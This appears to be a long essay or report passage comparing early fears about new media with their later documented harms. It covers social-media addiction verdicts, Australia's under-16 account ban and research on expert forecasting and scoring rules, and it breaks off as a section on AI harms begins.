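Courts reached conclusions faster than researchers did. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) describes two verdicts on consecutive days. On 24 March a New Mexico jury found against Meta in the state's child safety case, which led to the $375 million penalty. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used their platforms as a child. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $6 million after finding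 that both companies had designed and run their platforms negligently and should have warned young users of the risks.

In June the judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026) and denied Meta and Google a new trial (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta filed notice of appeal in July (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube also challenged the verdict (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

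No second jury has yet decided a case of this kind. A 15-year-old from Florida dropped his claims against Meta days before a July trial. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta paid him nothing, though he had already settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap. Two more teenagers settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube before their autumn trial, and Snap was finalising a settlement with them in early November. Thousands of similar suits remain.

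Governments have won much more. According to Lopez (2026), in *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*, the $567 million that the New Mexico judge added in August will pay for a programme for young people's mental health. The judge compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution, according to WPLG's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The $17 billion settlement with the states followed later that month. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* counts 29 states in the deal that a federal judge approved, while Ortutay counts 47 whose claims it settled.

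The $25 billion privacy penalty followed in October. Hendricks explains that jurors had counted about 43.9 million violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of about $219.5 billion. The judge instead imposed about $570 per violation. Meta had objected that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the company's false statements. Meanwhile, 46 other states and two territories settled their own cases for a total of $459 million.

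### Why a verdict is not a scientific finding

The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether two companies had been careless and whether that carelessness was a substantial cause of one woman's suffering. In a Californian civil case, only nine of twelve jurors have to agree, and they need only think a claim more likely true than not. Lawyers chose the evidence the jurors heard, and the plaintiff's case had been picked from thousands as a test. The jurors also had no control group to show how she might have fared without Instagram.

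The word "addiction" adds to the confusion. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks the word may fit a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not the vast majority of users. The column cites her view against the verdicts. Nesi's own argument is more favorable to the plaintiffs, because she thinks reserving the label for severe cases makes it easier to hold platforms responsible.

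If Nesi is right, a jury could be correct about one plaintiff while the trials were correct about the average. Suppose that social media makes 2 percent of teenagers worse by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.02. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold, researchers would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² ≈ 39,000

teenagers in each group. Few trials come near that size, yet in a population of 20 million adolescents 400,000 would be seriously worse off.

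### Australia's age limit

In December 2025 Australia began requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. A team led by University of Newcastle researchers surveyed 408 adolescents before the law took effect and again three months afterwards. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds had encountered an age check, but often they only had to state their age or supply a photograph. Between 15 and 19 percent used a fake account, and others used an account belonging to friends or family. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not change among younger children.

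Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports a clearer change in another survey, in which the share of children with a social media account fell from 52 to 42 percent. Eight in ten still used social media, which is possible because children can view some platforms without logging in. They did not appear to be moving to chatbots instead, since Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, notes no significant change in chatbot use.

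These results provide substantial evidence about enforcement but almost none about mental health. If giving up an account improved a child's well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, and one child in ten gave one up, average well-being would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian research which suggests that parents, schools and the age at which children start may matter as much as restricting access. But parents who delay a child's first account probably differ from other parents in many ways.

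### How the forecasts score

| Possible dominant harm | Measure that favours it | Nearest forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse adolescent mental health, compulsive use | Public concern; number of states suing | Paediatricians in 2011; Harris in 2013 | No early hit |
| Misuse of personal data | Legal action in dollars | Gross and Acquisti in 2005 | Ranked hit, in a paper about one danger |
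| Falsehood and political hostility | Public concern | Pariser in 2011 | Ranked hit, only just early, for a modest effect |
| Incitement to mass violence | Lives lost | Madden in 2015 | Ranked hit for Myanmar, after a first riot |
| Sexual exploitation of children | Public concern in 2006 | Press and Congress in 2006 | Late, and mostly wrong about the method |

Damage to mental health probably has the strongest claim to be the main harm in rich countries. It causes the most public concern, more governments have sued over it than over any other harm, and Braghieri and colleagues provide credible evidence that social media contributes to it. Nobody seems to have ranked it first before most teenagers had joined. The violence in Myanmar may be the worst harm in the table when measured by lives lost, and someone who knew the country gave Facebook a specific warning.

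Gross and Acquisti made the best forecast of social media as a whole, because they were early, specific and right about the mechanism, and they tested part of it themselves. They had one advantage over anyone trying to predict compulsive use in 2005, because the profiles they worried about already existed. Employees who could see what each new feature did to users were best placed to notice later dangers, but most American teenagers already had an account by the time Instagram's researchers wrote their slide about teenage girls.

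## Why have early fears and later harms so often differed?

The early fears that drew the most attention were televised violence, government dossiers, online pornography, brain cancer from phones and predators on MySpace. None is now the best-supported candidate for the main harm of its medium. At least five explanations are possible, and each fits some cases better than others.

### Fears carried over from the last medium

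Gruenberg observed in *Radio and the Child* (1935) that radio alarmed American parents much as films, cars, telephones, comic strips and cheap paperbacks had before it. Wartella and Reeves found in *Historical Trends in Research on Children and the Media* (1985) that researchers had also asked similar questions about the effects of each new medium.

Orben built these observations into a cycle with four stages:

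1. A new medium spreads, and people blame it for something that already worries them, such as juvenile crime or teenage depression.
2. Politicians win headlines by promising to protect children, and pass the question of what to do to scientists.
3. Scientists start almost from nothing, because no theory connects the new medium with what they learned about earlier ones. They ask whether it harms children in general, and only later which children, which content and which uses.
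4. Before they have useful answers, a newer medium arrives and the worry moves to that.

Comic books went through this cycle in the 1950s. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in 1954 that they contributed to many children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring in laws restricting comics. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games, song lyrics and YouTube.

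The fear of radiation also spread from colour televisions, some of which did leak X-rays, to office terminals and then to phones, even though the physics was different.

Fears borrowed from an earlier medium are sometimes justified. David Madden was right to compare Facebook in Myanmar with radio in Rwanda, because both could spread incitement quickly to people who trusted them. Orben's cycle also fits the computers of the 1960s poorly, since their critics worried about government and jobs and said little about children. The cycle is better at explaining why the same fears return than why they so often left out the largest harm.

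### Harms that are easy to picture

A second explanation is that people notice shocking content, bodily injury and danger to children but overlook displacement, the harm that comes from what people stop doing while they use a medium. But parents in the 1930s did notice displacement, although the loudest complaints were about radio programmes. Gruenberg reported that parents' most serious and most common complaint about radio was that it interfered with other activities, most of all family conversation, followed closely by reading and music practice.

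Gruenberg was fairly relaxed about the loss of conversation and music practice. She thought families might have to accept the competition and would need good reasons to keep up older pastimes.

*Children and Computers* (Wartella and Jennings, 2000) describes a similar shift in researchers' interests. Early studies of films, radio and television mostly measured how much time children spent on them and what they liked. Once a medium was common, researchers turned to the effects of its content. Yet a 1980 review of nearly 3,000 television studies linked the availability of television, whatever was on, with slower verbal development and less effort at school.

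People saw early that new media displaced activities such as conversation, but they did little about it. Lost conversations are harder to act on than a violent scene, which a senator can show at a hearing and demand that a network remove. They leave nothing to show, and no single company is clearly to blame for them. Slow changes are even harder to see. For example, no single voter could have noticed the fall in turnout that Gentzkow traced to television.

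People seem to fear harms that are both vivid and new, and to underestimate how much a new medium can increase familiar ones. Online fraud and car crashes caused by phone use are easy to picture, but both kinds of harm were already familiar. Fraud attracted less attention than pornography, and crashes attracted less than brain cancer.

### A new device in an old society

Forecasters may also imagine a new machine in a society that otherwise stays the same. In *Asking the wrong questions*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans gives the example of his grandfather, the science fiction writer Will Jenkins. Jenkins published a story in 1946 about a worldwide computer network that gave people information before they asked for it, but in the 1950s he could not understand why his daughter wanted to work.

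Evans was writing about a much larger set of predictions. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a survey of 82 experts for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. About half of the experts worked or consulted for RAND. They were divided into six panels and answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Between rounds they saw a summary of their panel's answers, and those who disagreed with the majority had to give reasons. This procedure, called the Delphi method, lets experts influence one another without meeting, so that a famous or persuasive member can't dominate.

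When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question to their panel, the range of dates covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. This closer agreement doesn't mean that the forecasts became more accurate.

Evans points out that the experts on automation often got the order wrong. They expected machine translation, household robots and automated medical diagnosis by about 1990, but thought that a newspaper printed in the home might take until 2020. They put centralised wiretapping last, in 2030 or never. They also did not foresee general-purpose computing, the internet or mobile phones. In Evans's view, they pictured a separate machine for each existing task rather than the single machine that arrived, which software could adapt to almost any task.

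He is a little harsh, because he looks only at the automation panel. The science panel expected a central store of data, open to many users, by the early 1980s. But this store was still a single large facility, much like the national data centre that Richard Ruggles's committee proposed the following year.

Nor did the experts assume that society would stand still. Nearly all of the automation panel thought unemployment would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Gordon and Helmer themselves suggested that earning a living might become a privilege rather than a necessity. The population panel seems to have expected too much change, since its typical forecast was 8 billion people by 2100. The world had 7.8 billion by 2020, as Bauman (2020) notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*

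The questions were a bigger problem than the assumptions. The panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, preventing war, and weapons. None was about how people would communicate or spend time with their families. The report lists wiretapping as a device and gives a date for it, but Gordon and Helmer did not include privacy among the four dangers they singled out, which were war, unequal distribution of resources, automation and the misuse of genetics. They admitted that their method could not uncover the unexpected.

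### Products that changed after the forecast

Early critics of a medium often judge a product that its owners later change. For example, the advertising executive Roy Durstine wrote in *The Future of Radio Advertising in the United States* (1935) that radio commercials became annoying in about 1930. Until then, sponsors had advertised lightly because they thought they had to win listeners over. Then one sponsor told its announcers to repeat its selling points aggressively. People complained loudly, but its sales rose and the other sponsors copied it. A critic who judged radio advertising by the programmes of 1925 would have found little to object to.

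This explanation works best for social media, where ranked feeds and endless scrolling came years after the first profiles. Even there, it covers only part of the harm, since Facebook was already making students' mental health slightly worse before it had a feed. The explanation works less well for television, because American broadcasters took over radio's commercial model. Bruce Barton, who made his living from radio advertising, knew how stations earned money and still expected newspapers to benefit.

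Forecasters can also foresee a business model that arrives later than the technology. The videotex researchers of 1982 expected advertisers' money to determine how fast videotex spread, and Justin Hall warned about personalised advertising in 1995, when the web had very little of it.

### Warnings that people acted on

Some feared harms may have stayed small because people took the fear seriously. In Gordon and Helmer's analysis of forecasting, an event has probability e if nobody publishes a forecast, and f(x) if someone announces that its probability is x. f(x) equals e when the announcement changes nothing, but falls as x rises when the announcement leads people to prevent the event.

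Suppose that the chance of a serious harm is 80 percent if nobody gives a warning, and that

f(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x.

Suppose a harm has an 80 percent chance of happening if nobody expects it, and that a public forecast of x prompts enough prevention to lower the chance to 0.8 − 0.6x. A forecaster who announces 80 percent then reduces the true chance to 0.8 − 0.48, or 32 percent. Only a forecast of 50 percent stays correct after people react to it, because that is the solution to x = 0.8 − 0.6x. In practice nobody knows how much a forecast changes the outcome, so a critic can't make this calculation, and a historian can't easily tell a false alarm from a warning that prevented the harm.

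The warnings about X-rays from televisions are the most likely to have succeeded here, because a recall and a legal limit followed them. Warnings about the national data centre may also have succeeded, since the government dropped the plan. In the 1940s, radio networks suspended their most objectionable children's programmes after parents wrote to sponsors, according to Wartella and Jennings.

Prevention can't explain why most of the other predicted harms stayed small. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on showing minors indecent material online, and people went on holding phones to their heads for decades. Even if prevention kept some predicted harms small, it wouldn't explain why forecasters missed the harms that grew large.

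### Is "panic" a fair word?

Orben calls these episodes technology panics, a term that comes from sociology. In 1972, Stanley Cohen described how a person, group or event can suddenly seem a severe threat to a society's values. Later writers listed five signs of such a "moral panic", which Garland sets out in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*. People are anxious, they are hostile to a group they see as villains, they broadly agree with one another, they exaggerate the threat, and their alarm rises and fades quickly.

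Exaggeration is difficult to judge because it depends on the size of the harm, which is usually what people are arguing about. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici*, concludes that science cannot determine the right amount of concern. That goes too far for some claims. Marty Rimm's critics, for example, could show that pornographic groups accounted for a tiny part of internet traffic. But measurement cannot establish how worried a parent should be about a picture that upsets one child in sixteen.

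Garland observes that calling a reaction a moral panic is now a standard way to play down an alarm in public debate. Jock Young, one of the sociologists who developed the idea, objected when others applied it to crime in the United States, because he thought the crime there was a real and serious problem.

The argument over teenagers and social media has the same difficulty. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, quoted in Creators' *Moral Panic?*, said that "we're probably in the midst of another moral panic" and that he had advised Jonathan Haidt not to publish his book. Haidt's colleague Zach Rausch told Fortune that scepticism is justified after past panics, but that this time is different. Neither remark settles whether social media harms teenagers, because earlier false alarms are a reason to demand good evidence about social media but are not evidence about it.

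It is also unclear how many of the earlier alarms were false. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* quotes Socrates' complaint that writing would make learners forgetful because they would stop using their memories. He was probably right that people who write things down memorise less, even though people no longer mind. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones, in which the fear faded as people adapted. Yet portable cameras did make it harder to avoid being photographed by strangers.

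A fear that keeps returning may therefore have been partly right each time. Parents in 1935 said that radio was replacing conversation and reading. The 1961 comparison of two Canadian towns supports much the same complaint about television, and the 2025 trial that blocked mobile internet supports it about phones.

Parents can see that a child has stopped reading or is awake at midnight, but they are much less able to see what caused a child's depression. *The Case Against Social Media* cites a 2025 survey in which 44 percent of American parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. When Gruenberg asked mothers why a radio programme was bad for their children, their answers usually amounted to not liking it themselves.

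### Studying harm faster

If answers always come too late, researchers could try to produce them sooner. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with a London inquest into the death of Molly Russell, aged 14. The inquest blamed online content, along with depression, while scientists were still debating whether such content does harm.

They also attribute the delay partly to technology companies. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, they argue that these companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and data. As a result, they say, good causal evidence arrives late and governments hesitate to regulate without it, which gives the companies even less reason to pay for research.

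Orben and Matias propose that members of the public report harms to a registry, just as crashes are already recorded to make cars safer. Panels of citizens or experts would decide how much evidence is needed to start testing a remedy, and would require less if a company obstructed research. Scientists would test remedies while still investigating the harm, since a remedy that works also provides evidence about the cause.

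Lowering the standard of evidence risks restricting things that do little harm. When legislators restricted comic books, they acted on one psychiatrist's weak research, and the comics were probably not causing much delinquency. Orben's earlier paper suggests monitoring each policy after it starts and correcting it if it fails. Testing remedies on a small scale first, as she and Matias now recommend, would reduce the risk further.

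Registries can also miss harms that people don't notice. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, which supports public reporting, acknowledges that people can't always see how they are harmed, such as when they pay more than other customers for the same service. Displacement is even less likely to appear in a registry, because few people would think to report a book they didn't read or an election they ignored. Registries would probably work well for fraud, extortion and dangerous products. To detect displacement, researchers would need to record how people spend their time before and after a new medium arrives.

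## What did the most accurate warnings have in common?

Each medium has several candidates for its dominant harm. The table lists the best-supported candidate first.

| Medium | Loudest early fear | Candidates for the dominant harm | Closest early forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | Violent programmes | Less political knowledge and voting; weaker thinking | Arnheim, 1935 | Listed hit at best on voting; ranked hit on thinking |
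| Personal computers | Government dossiers | Wage inequality; loss of privacy | Ad Hoc Committee, 1964, on wages; Gallagher and Miller, 1966–67, on privacy | Miss on wages; ranked hit on privacy, though for large computers |
| Internet | Pornography reaching children | Fraud; commercial surveillance | Rheingold, 1993, on fraud; Agre, 1994, on surveillance | Listed hit on fraud; ranked hit on surveillance, his only subject |
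| Smartphones | Brain cancer | Car crashes; lost time and attention | Fumento, 1993, on crashes | Ranked hit on crashes; miss on attention |
| Social media | Predators | Worse adolescent mental health; misuse of personal data | Gross and Acquisti, 2005, on data | Miss on mental health; ranked hit on data |

Only one of the five media has a ranked hit when warnings are judged against the first candidate harm in each row, and that hit is the warning about phones and driving. Choosing the most convenient candidate in each row would give all five a ranked hit, but the lower count is fairer because the higher one depends on picking the harm to suit the forecast.

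A feature shared by accurate warnings is interesting only if inaccurate warnings usually lack it. Looking only at successes can mislead, as an experiment in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* shows. Researchers showed people successful companies whose founders had all dropped out of college, or had all graduated, and then asked them to bet on a new firm. Those who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a firm founded by a dropout, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues in *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that a proper test of a forecasting method compares its rates of success and failure with those of other methods.

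### Mechanism and displacement

Several of the best warnings, including Miller's and Gross and Acquisti's, explained how the harm would happen. But the Ad Hoc Committee argued just as carefully that mass unemployment was coming, and Agre that complaints could stop junk email, and both were wrong. They overlooked how people might respond, since the government could raise demand and advertisers could hide their names. Gross and Acquisti had to assume less, because every step they described was already possible when they wrote.

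Warnings based on shocking content have a poor record, as the fears about pornography and television violence show. There is at least one important exception, David Madden's warning about Myanmar, which was largely about hateful posts and proved correct. The cancer scare, by contrast, had nothing to do with content.

Forecasters who asked what a medium would displace were also sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Arnheim thought pictures would displace the work of describing things in words, and he came closest to foreseeing television's main harm. Waldrop and Borkin expected home printing to displace newspaper presses, but it didn't. Stoll was confident that online databases would not replace the daily newspaper, but readers and advertisers later moved online.

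The writer Nicholas Carr made a displacement argument in his 2008 Atlantic essay "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" He feared that skimming the web was crowding out deep reading and concentration. By then the internet was already widespread, but smartphones were still new. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) describes a survey of experts from 2009 and 2010 in which 81 percent agreed that by 2020 the internet would have enhanced human intelligence and that Carr was wrong. Another 16 percent chose the opposite statement.

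Carr said in 2020 that research had since supported him. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued against him, admitted that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, because he and his colleagues had thought of the internet as a technology for handling information. The evidence on intelligence is still mixed. Vogels and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found signs of damage to attention but also some support for Cascio's view that the internet lets people go beyond what they have learned.

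### Money and measurement

Thinking about who would pay helped Justin Hall and the videotex researchers of 1982 foresee manipulation. Lauren Weinstein and Bruce Barton also thought about advertising, but they guessed wrong. This approach works only if the forecaster correctly guesses who will pay.

Knowing where an industry's revenue comes from may help predict how hard a harm will be to stop. According to a New York Times report republished by NDTV, the industry analyst Kevin Roe estimated that American wireless companies got at least 75 percent of their revenue from drivers in the 1980s and early 1990s. One 1984 advertisement showed an executive behind the wheel with the question, "Can your secretary take dictation at 55 mph?" Anyone who knew where the revenue came from could have predicted that these companies would not discourage calls from cars. In 2001 several of them opposed a California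 bill requiring hands-free devices, although their own brochures told customers to use such devices. The state's law did not take effect until 2008.

Warnings have been more accurate when forecasters measured an early version of the harm, at least for harms that appear quickly. Redelmeier and Tibshirani measured crash risk, Fred Cohen tested a computer virus, and Gross and Acquisti counted exposed personal details, all before the danger reached its full size.

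Early measurements of slower harms misled people in both directions. Westin and Baker's check on computerised records was falsely reassuring, while Robert Kraut's evidence of loneliness and the first large study of computer terminals and miscarriage raised alarms that later research mostly did not confirm. Most of Marty Rimm's material on pornography did not come from the internet. A measurement helps when it covers the right activity, it includes a fair comparison and the damage doesn't take decades to show.

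### Conditions and commercial interests

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson stated the conditions under which the internet would divide people. It is hard to find a conditional warning that clearly failed, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because unmet conditions can excuse a wrong forecast. The Ad Hoc Committee's forecast that private employers would add few jobs depended partly on machines spreading to services. When employers added millions of jobs, a defender could still say that the machines had not spread far enough. Conditions make a warning more informative only if its author also says how likely those conditions are.

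Many of the better warnings came from academics, but independence from the industry did not guarantee accuracy. Agre's mistaken reassurance about junk email also came from an academic, and the Ad Hoc Committee was also wrong, though it did not sell computers. People can also have a stake in alarm, as John McAfee did when he predicted millions of infections while selling antivirus software.

Some people with a stake in a product saw its dangers clearly. Martin Cooper, the Motorola engineer who developed the first portable mobile phone, recalled in 2009 that he had told a Michigan commission in the early 1960s that "there should be a lock on the dial" to stop people from dialling while driving. If his memory is right, this is by far the earliest good warning about phones and crashes. But by 2009 the problem was well known, and he also said he hadn't expected the roads to fill with distracted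 drivers.

Other insiders noticed the danger of talking on the phone while driving. Bob Lucky, a former executive director at Bell Labs, told the Times that he had known drivers on the phone weren't fully watching the road but hadn't thought much about it. In 1990 David Strayer, a junior researcher at the phone company GTE, asked a supervisor whether the company should study the risk. He remembered the supervisor replying, "Why would we want to know that?" Strayer left for a university, where he found, using a driving simulator, that drivers were about four times as likely to crash while talking on a phone.

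Commercial interest seems to affect what people investigate and publish more than what they notice. Pool's advice to ask what a forecaster knows about the activity at risk is therefore more useful than checking only whether the forecaster is independent. Cooper knew about talking on the phone while driving because he had missed his own exits doing it.

None of the six marks reliably separates good warnings from bad ones. Early measurement comes closest, but only for harms that appear quickly, and most of the harms at the top of the table for television, computers and social media appeared slowly.

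### Tetlock's experts

Research on forecasting in general offers far more data. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). The experts included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who answered questions such as whether inflation would rise or a president's party would lose power. Dan Gardner and Tetlock report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting more of the same.

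Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates at forecasting. But experts were no more accurate when they had more years of experience or were forecasting within their own field, which matches what Wise found for technology.

How the experts thought did affect their accuracy. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects and were unusually ready to call things certain or impossible. Those he called foxes used many ideas and sources, changed direction as they reasoned, and were less sure of themselves. The foxes did better, though not by a wide margin, and formal statistical models beat both groups. In the same exchange, the economist John Cochrane defended the hedgehogs, arguing that people react to one another in too many ways for anyone to track, so forecasters have to rely on a few simple principles.

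Arnheim and the Ad Hoc Committee were both hedgehogs. Arnheim derived almost everything from the difference between pictures and words. A hedgehog who insists on one danger scores a ranked hit if that danger proves to be the right one. A fox who sees ten dangers will probably list them all, and can then score only listed hits. Scoring ranked hits above listed ones therefore favours hedgehogs, who did worse than foxes in Tetlock's study.

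*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, showed that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. People who overreact to weak evidence make extreme predictions more often, so they also get more of them right. The paper drew on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a Wall Street Journal survey of economic forecasters.

Suppose that one new technology in 20 causes a disaster. Of 100 critics, 80 are careful. They raise the alarm for 10 percent of the disasters and 1 percent of the harmless technologies. The other 20 are alarmists who raise it half the time, whatever the technology. When a disaster comes, about 8 careful critics and 10 alarmists will have predicted it, so most of the celebrated prophets will be alarmists. But the next alarm from an alarmist has only a 5 percent chance of being right, the same as a random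 guess. For a careful critic, the chance is

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34,

or about one in three. Only their records on harmless technologies could tell the two kinds of critic apart.

### Ten years and beyond

Media harms take years or decades to emerge, but most of Tetlock's evidence covers much shorter periods. In his later tournament for the US intelligence community, the Good Judgment Project, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy. About a year before a question closed, ordinary volunteers did roughly no better than chance at judging which outcome was more likely, though the best forecasters did substantially better. Tetlock once wrote that nobody had shown they could predict politics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from a few lucky hits.

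He has since found some evidence of longer foresight. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The main measure was the Brier score,

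(f − x)²,

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 on the nuclear questions, compared with 0.057 for other well-informed people. When they thought a country more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. Specialists and non-specialists did about equally well on borders, scoring 0.097 and 0.092. Error grew with time on both subjects, but two and a half times as fast for borders.

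This was a small study, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of being right. A country needs years to build a bomb and often leaves signs that it is trying, whereas a company can redesign a news feed in weeks. The results show that some foresight over 25 years is possible, but they are weak evidence that forecasters can see that far ahead about media.

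In 1997 the study's proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the others put it at 13 percent. None were used, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if any had been. A good record in ordinary times may therefore come partly from dismissing catastrophes that happen not to occur. To discourage this, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a disaster strikes, someone who gave it a 10 percent chance has a Brier score of 0.81 and someone who gave it 1 percent has 0.98, which is not much worse. The second person's logarithmic score is twice the first's, at 4.6 compared with 2.3.

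### Vague forecasts and specific ones

A vague forecast is nearly impossible to refute. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of forecasters who in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be. Specific forecasts usually turn out to be wrong in some detail. Muehlhauser also cites a 1980 prediction that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so a strict grader would mark the prediction wrong, even though it was only about 4 percent too high and still useful to planners.

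Warnings about media are also hard to grade. Arnheim's warning about shrinking minds is still open to debate 90 years later, whereas job figures soon refuted the Ad Hoc Committee's forecast. The statement about intelligence that 81 percent of experts endorsed in 2010 is hard to grade because, as Vogels and colleagues note, intelligence has no standard definition. A forecast that doesn't say how large a change will be can be correct and still hide a large error. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, rightly doubted in 2007 or 2008 that the internet would make society more tolerant, but said in 2020 that division had become much worse than she had foreseen.

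Giving a probability removes much of the penalty for being specific. Suppose that most observers give a precisely described harm a 5 percent chance, a critic gives it 30 percent, and the critic is right about the odds. The harm will fail to appear 70 percent of the time, and newspapers will call the critic wrong. But by the logarithmic score, the critic gains 1.79 points on everyone else when the harm occurs and loses only 0.31 when it doesn't. The average advantage is

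0.3 × 1.79 − 0.7 × 0.31 ≈ 0.32.

Over many forecasts, the critic would come out well ahead despite usually being "wrong". The closest forecasts in the table included no probabilities, so nobody can score them this way.

Some harms are hard to define precisely in advance. Open Philanthropy describes a way around this, which is to have people forecast what named judges will later decide. One question asked whether two companies would produce fairly convincing evidence of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two people would judge the answer, and three physicists would decide if those two disagreed. A critic of a new medium could similarly predict that in ten years most of a named panel would consider lost sleep its largest harm. The forecast would depend partly on the judges' opinions, but it could be proved wrong.

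### How little five cases can establish

Five media are too few to test six marks. Suppose that none of the marks has any value and that each is as likely as not to match the outcome in any one case. The chance that a given mark matches all five outcomes is 1 in 32. With six independent marks, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is

1 − (31/32)⁶ ≈ 0.17,

or 17 percent.

The five cases also overlap, which makes a chance fit more likely. Smartphones carry social media, both depend on the internet, and privacy comes up in almost every case. If the five media count as only three independent cases, the chance that a mark with no predictive value fits perfectly rises to 55 percent. Whoever selects the forecasts also knows how things turned out, and can easily read a clear mechanism into a warning that succeeded and a muddled one into a warning that failed.

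### A better study

A more convincing study would start from predictions that nobody had chosen for their accuracy. It could work as follows.

1. Researchers choose about 30 technologies, including flops such as videotex, and collect predictions of harm from a fixed period before each one spread.
2. They draw predictions at random, taking no more than one from each person, and remove names, dates and professions. They also reword famous phrases that would give the author away.
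3. One group of raters records whether each prediction has a mechanism, mentions displacement, states conditions and so on.
4. A second group ranks the harms of each technology on measures fixed in advance, without seeing the predictions.
5. A third group compares the two and scores each prediction as a ranked hit, a listed hit, a miss or too vague to judge.
6. The researchers compare the results with a simple baseline, such as always predicting the main harm of the previous medium.

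Separating the groups matters because raters already know how the internet turned out, and knowing that a prediction came true may make them judge its reasoning more generously.

The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 20 percent of predictions without a mechanism succeed, compared with 30 percent of those with one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold, researchers would need

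(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

predictions of each kind, or 580 in all. If they could establish outcomes only as often as Mullins did, they would have to collect just over 1,000 predictions.

Elon University's collection of early internet predictions is a natural starting point, but many of its thousand or so forecasters predicted benefits, so it would supply few warnings if each person could contribute only one prediction. Because the predictions are all about the internet, they can show which critics understood it, but not whether the same habits of thought would have worked for television.

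Even a large archive could not show whether explaining a mechanism makes forecasts more accurate, because people who explain their mechanisms may just be more careful. In that case, telling a careless critic to add a mechanism would not help. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to three groups before they forecast the harms of a new technology. One group would describe a mechanism, another would list what users would stop doing, and the third would get no advice. The results would take ten years or more to arrive, so the archival study should come first.

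## How have forecasts of AI harm fared so far?

Nobody has yet shown that one harm of artificial intelligence outweighs the rest, so any score for an AI forecast is provisional. Most people first encountered the current technology in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Four years after television began to spread quickly, the best study of its effect on voters was still half a century away.

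AI's main harm already depends on which of the usual measures is used. Fraud may have caused the largest financial losses, and mistaken military strikes the most deaths. Human extinction was probably the harm that most concerned the public in the autumn of 2026. The copying of books may rank first by legal action, since Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books.

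### Hacking and fraud

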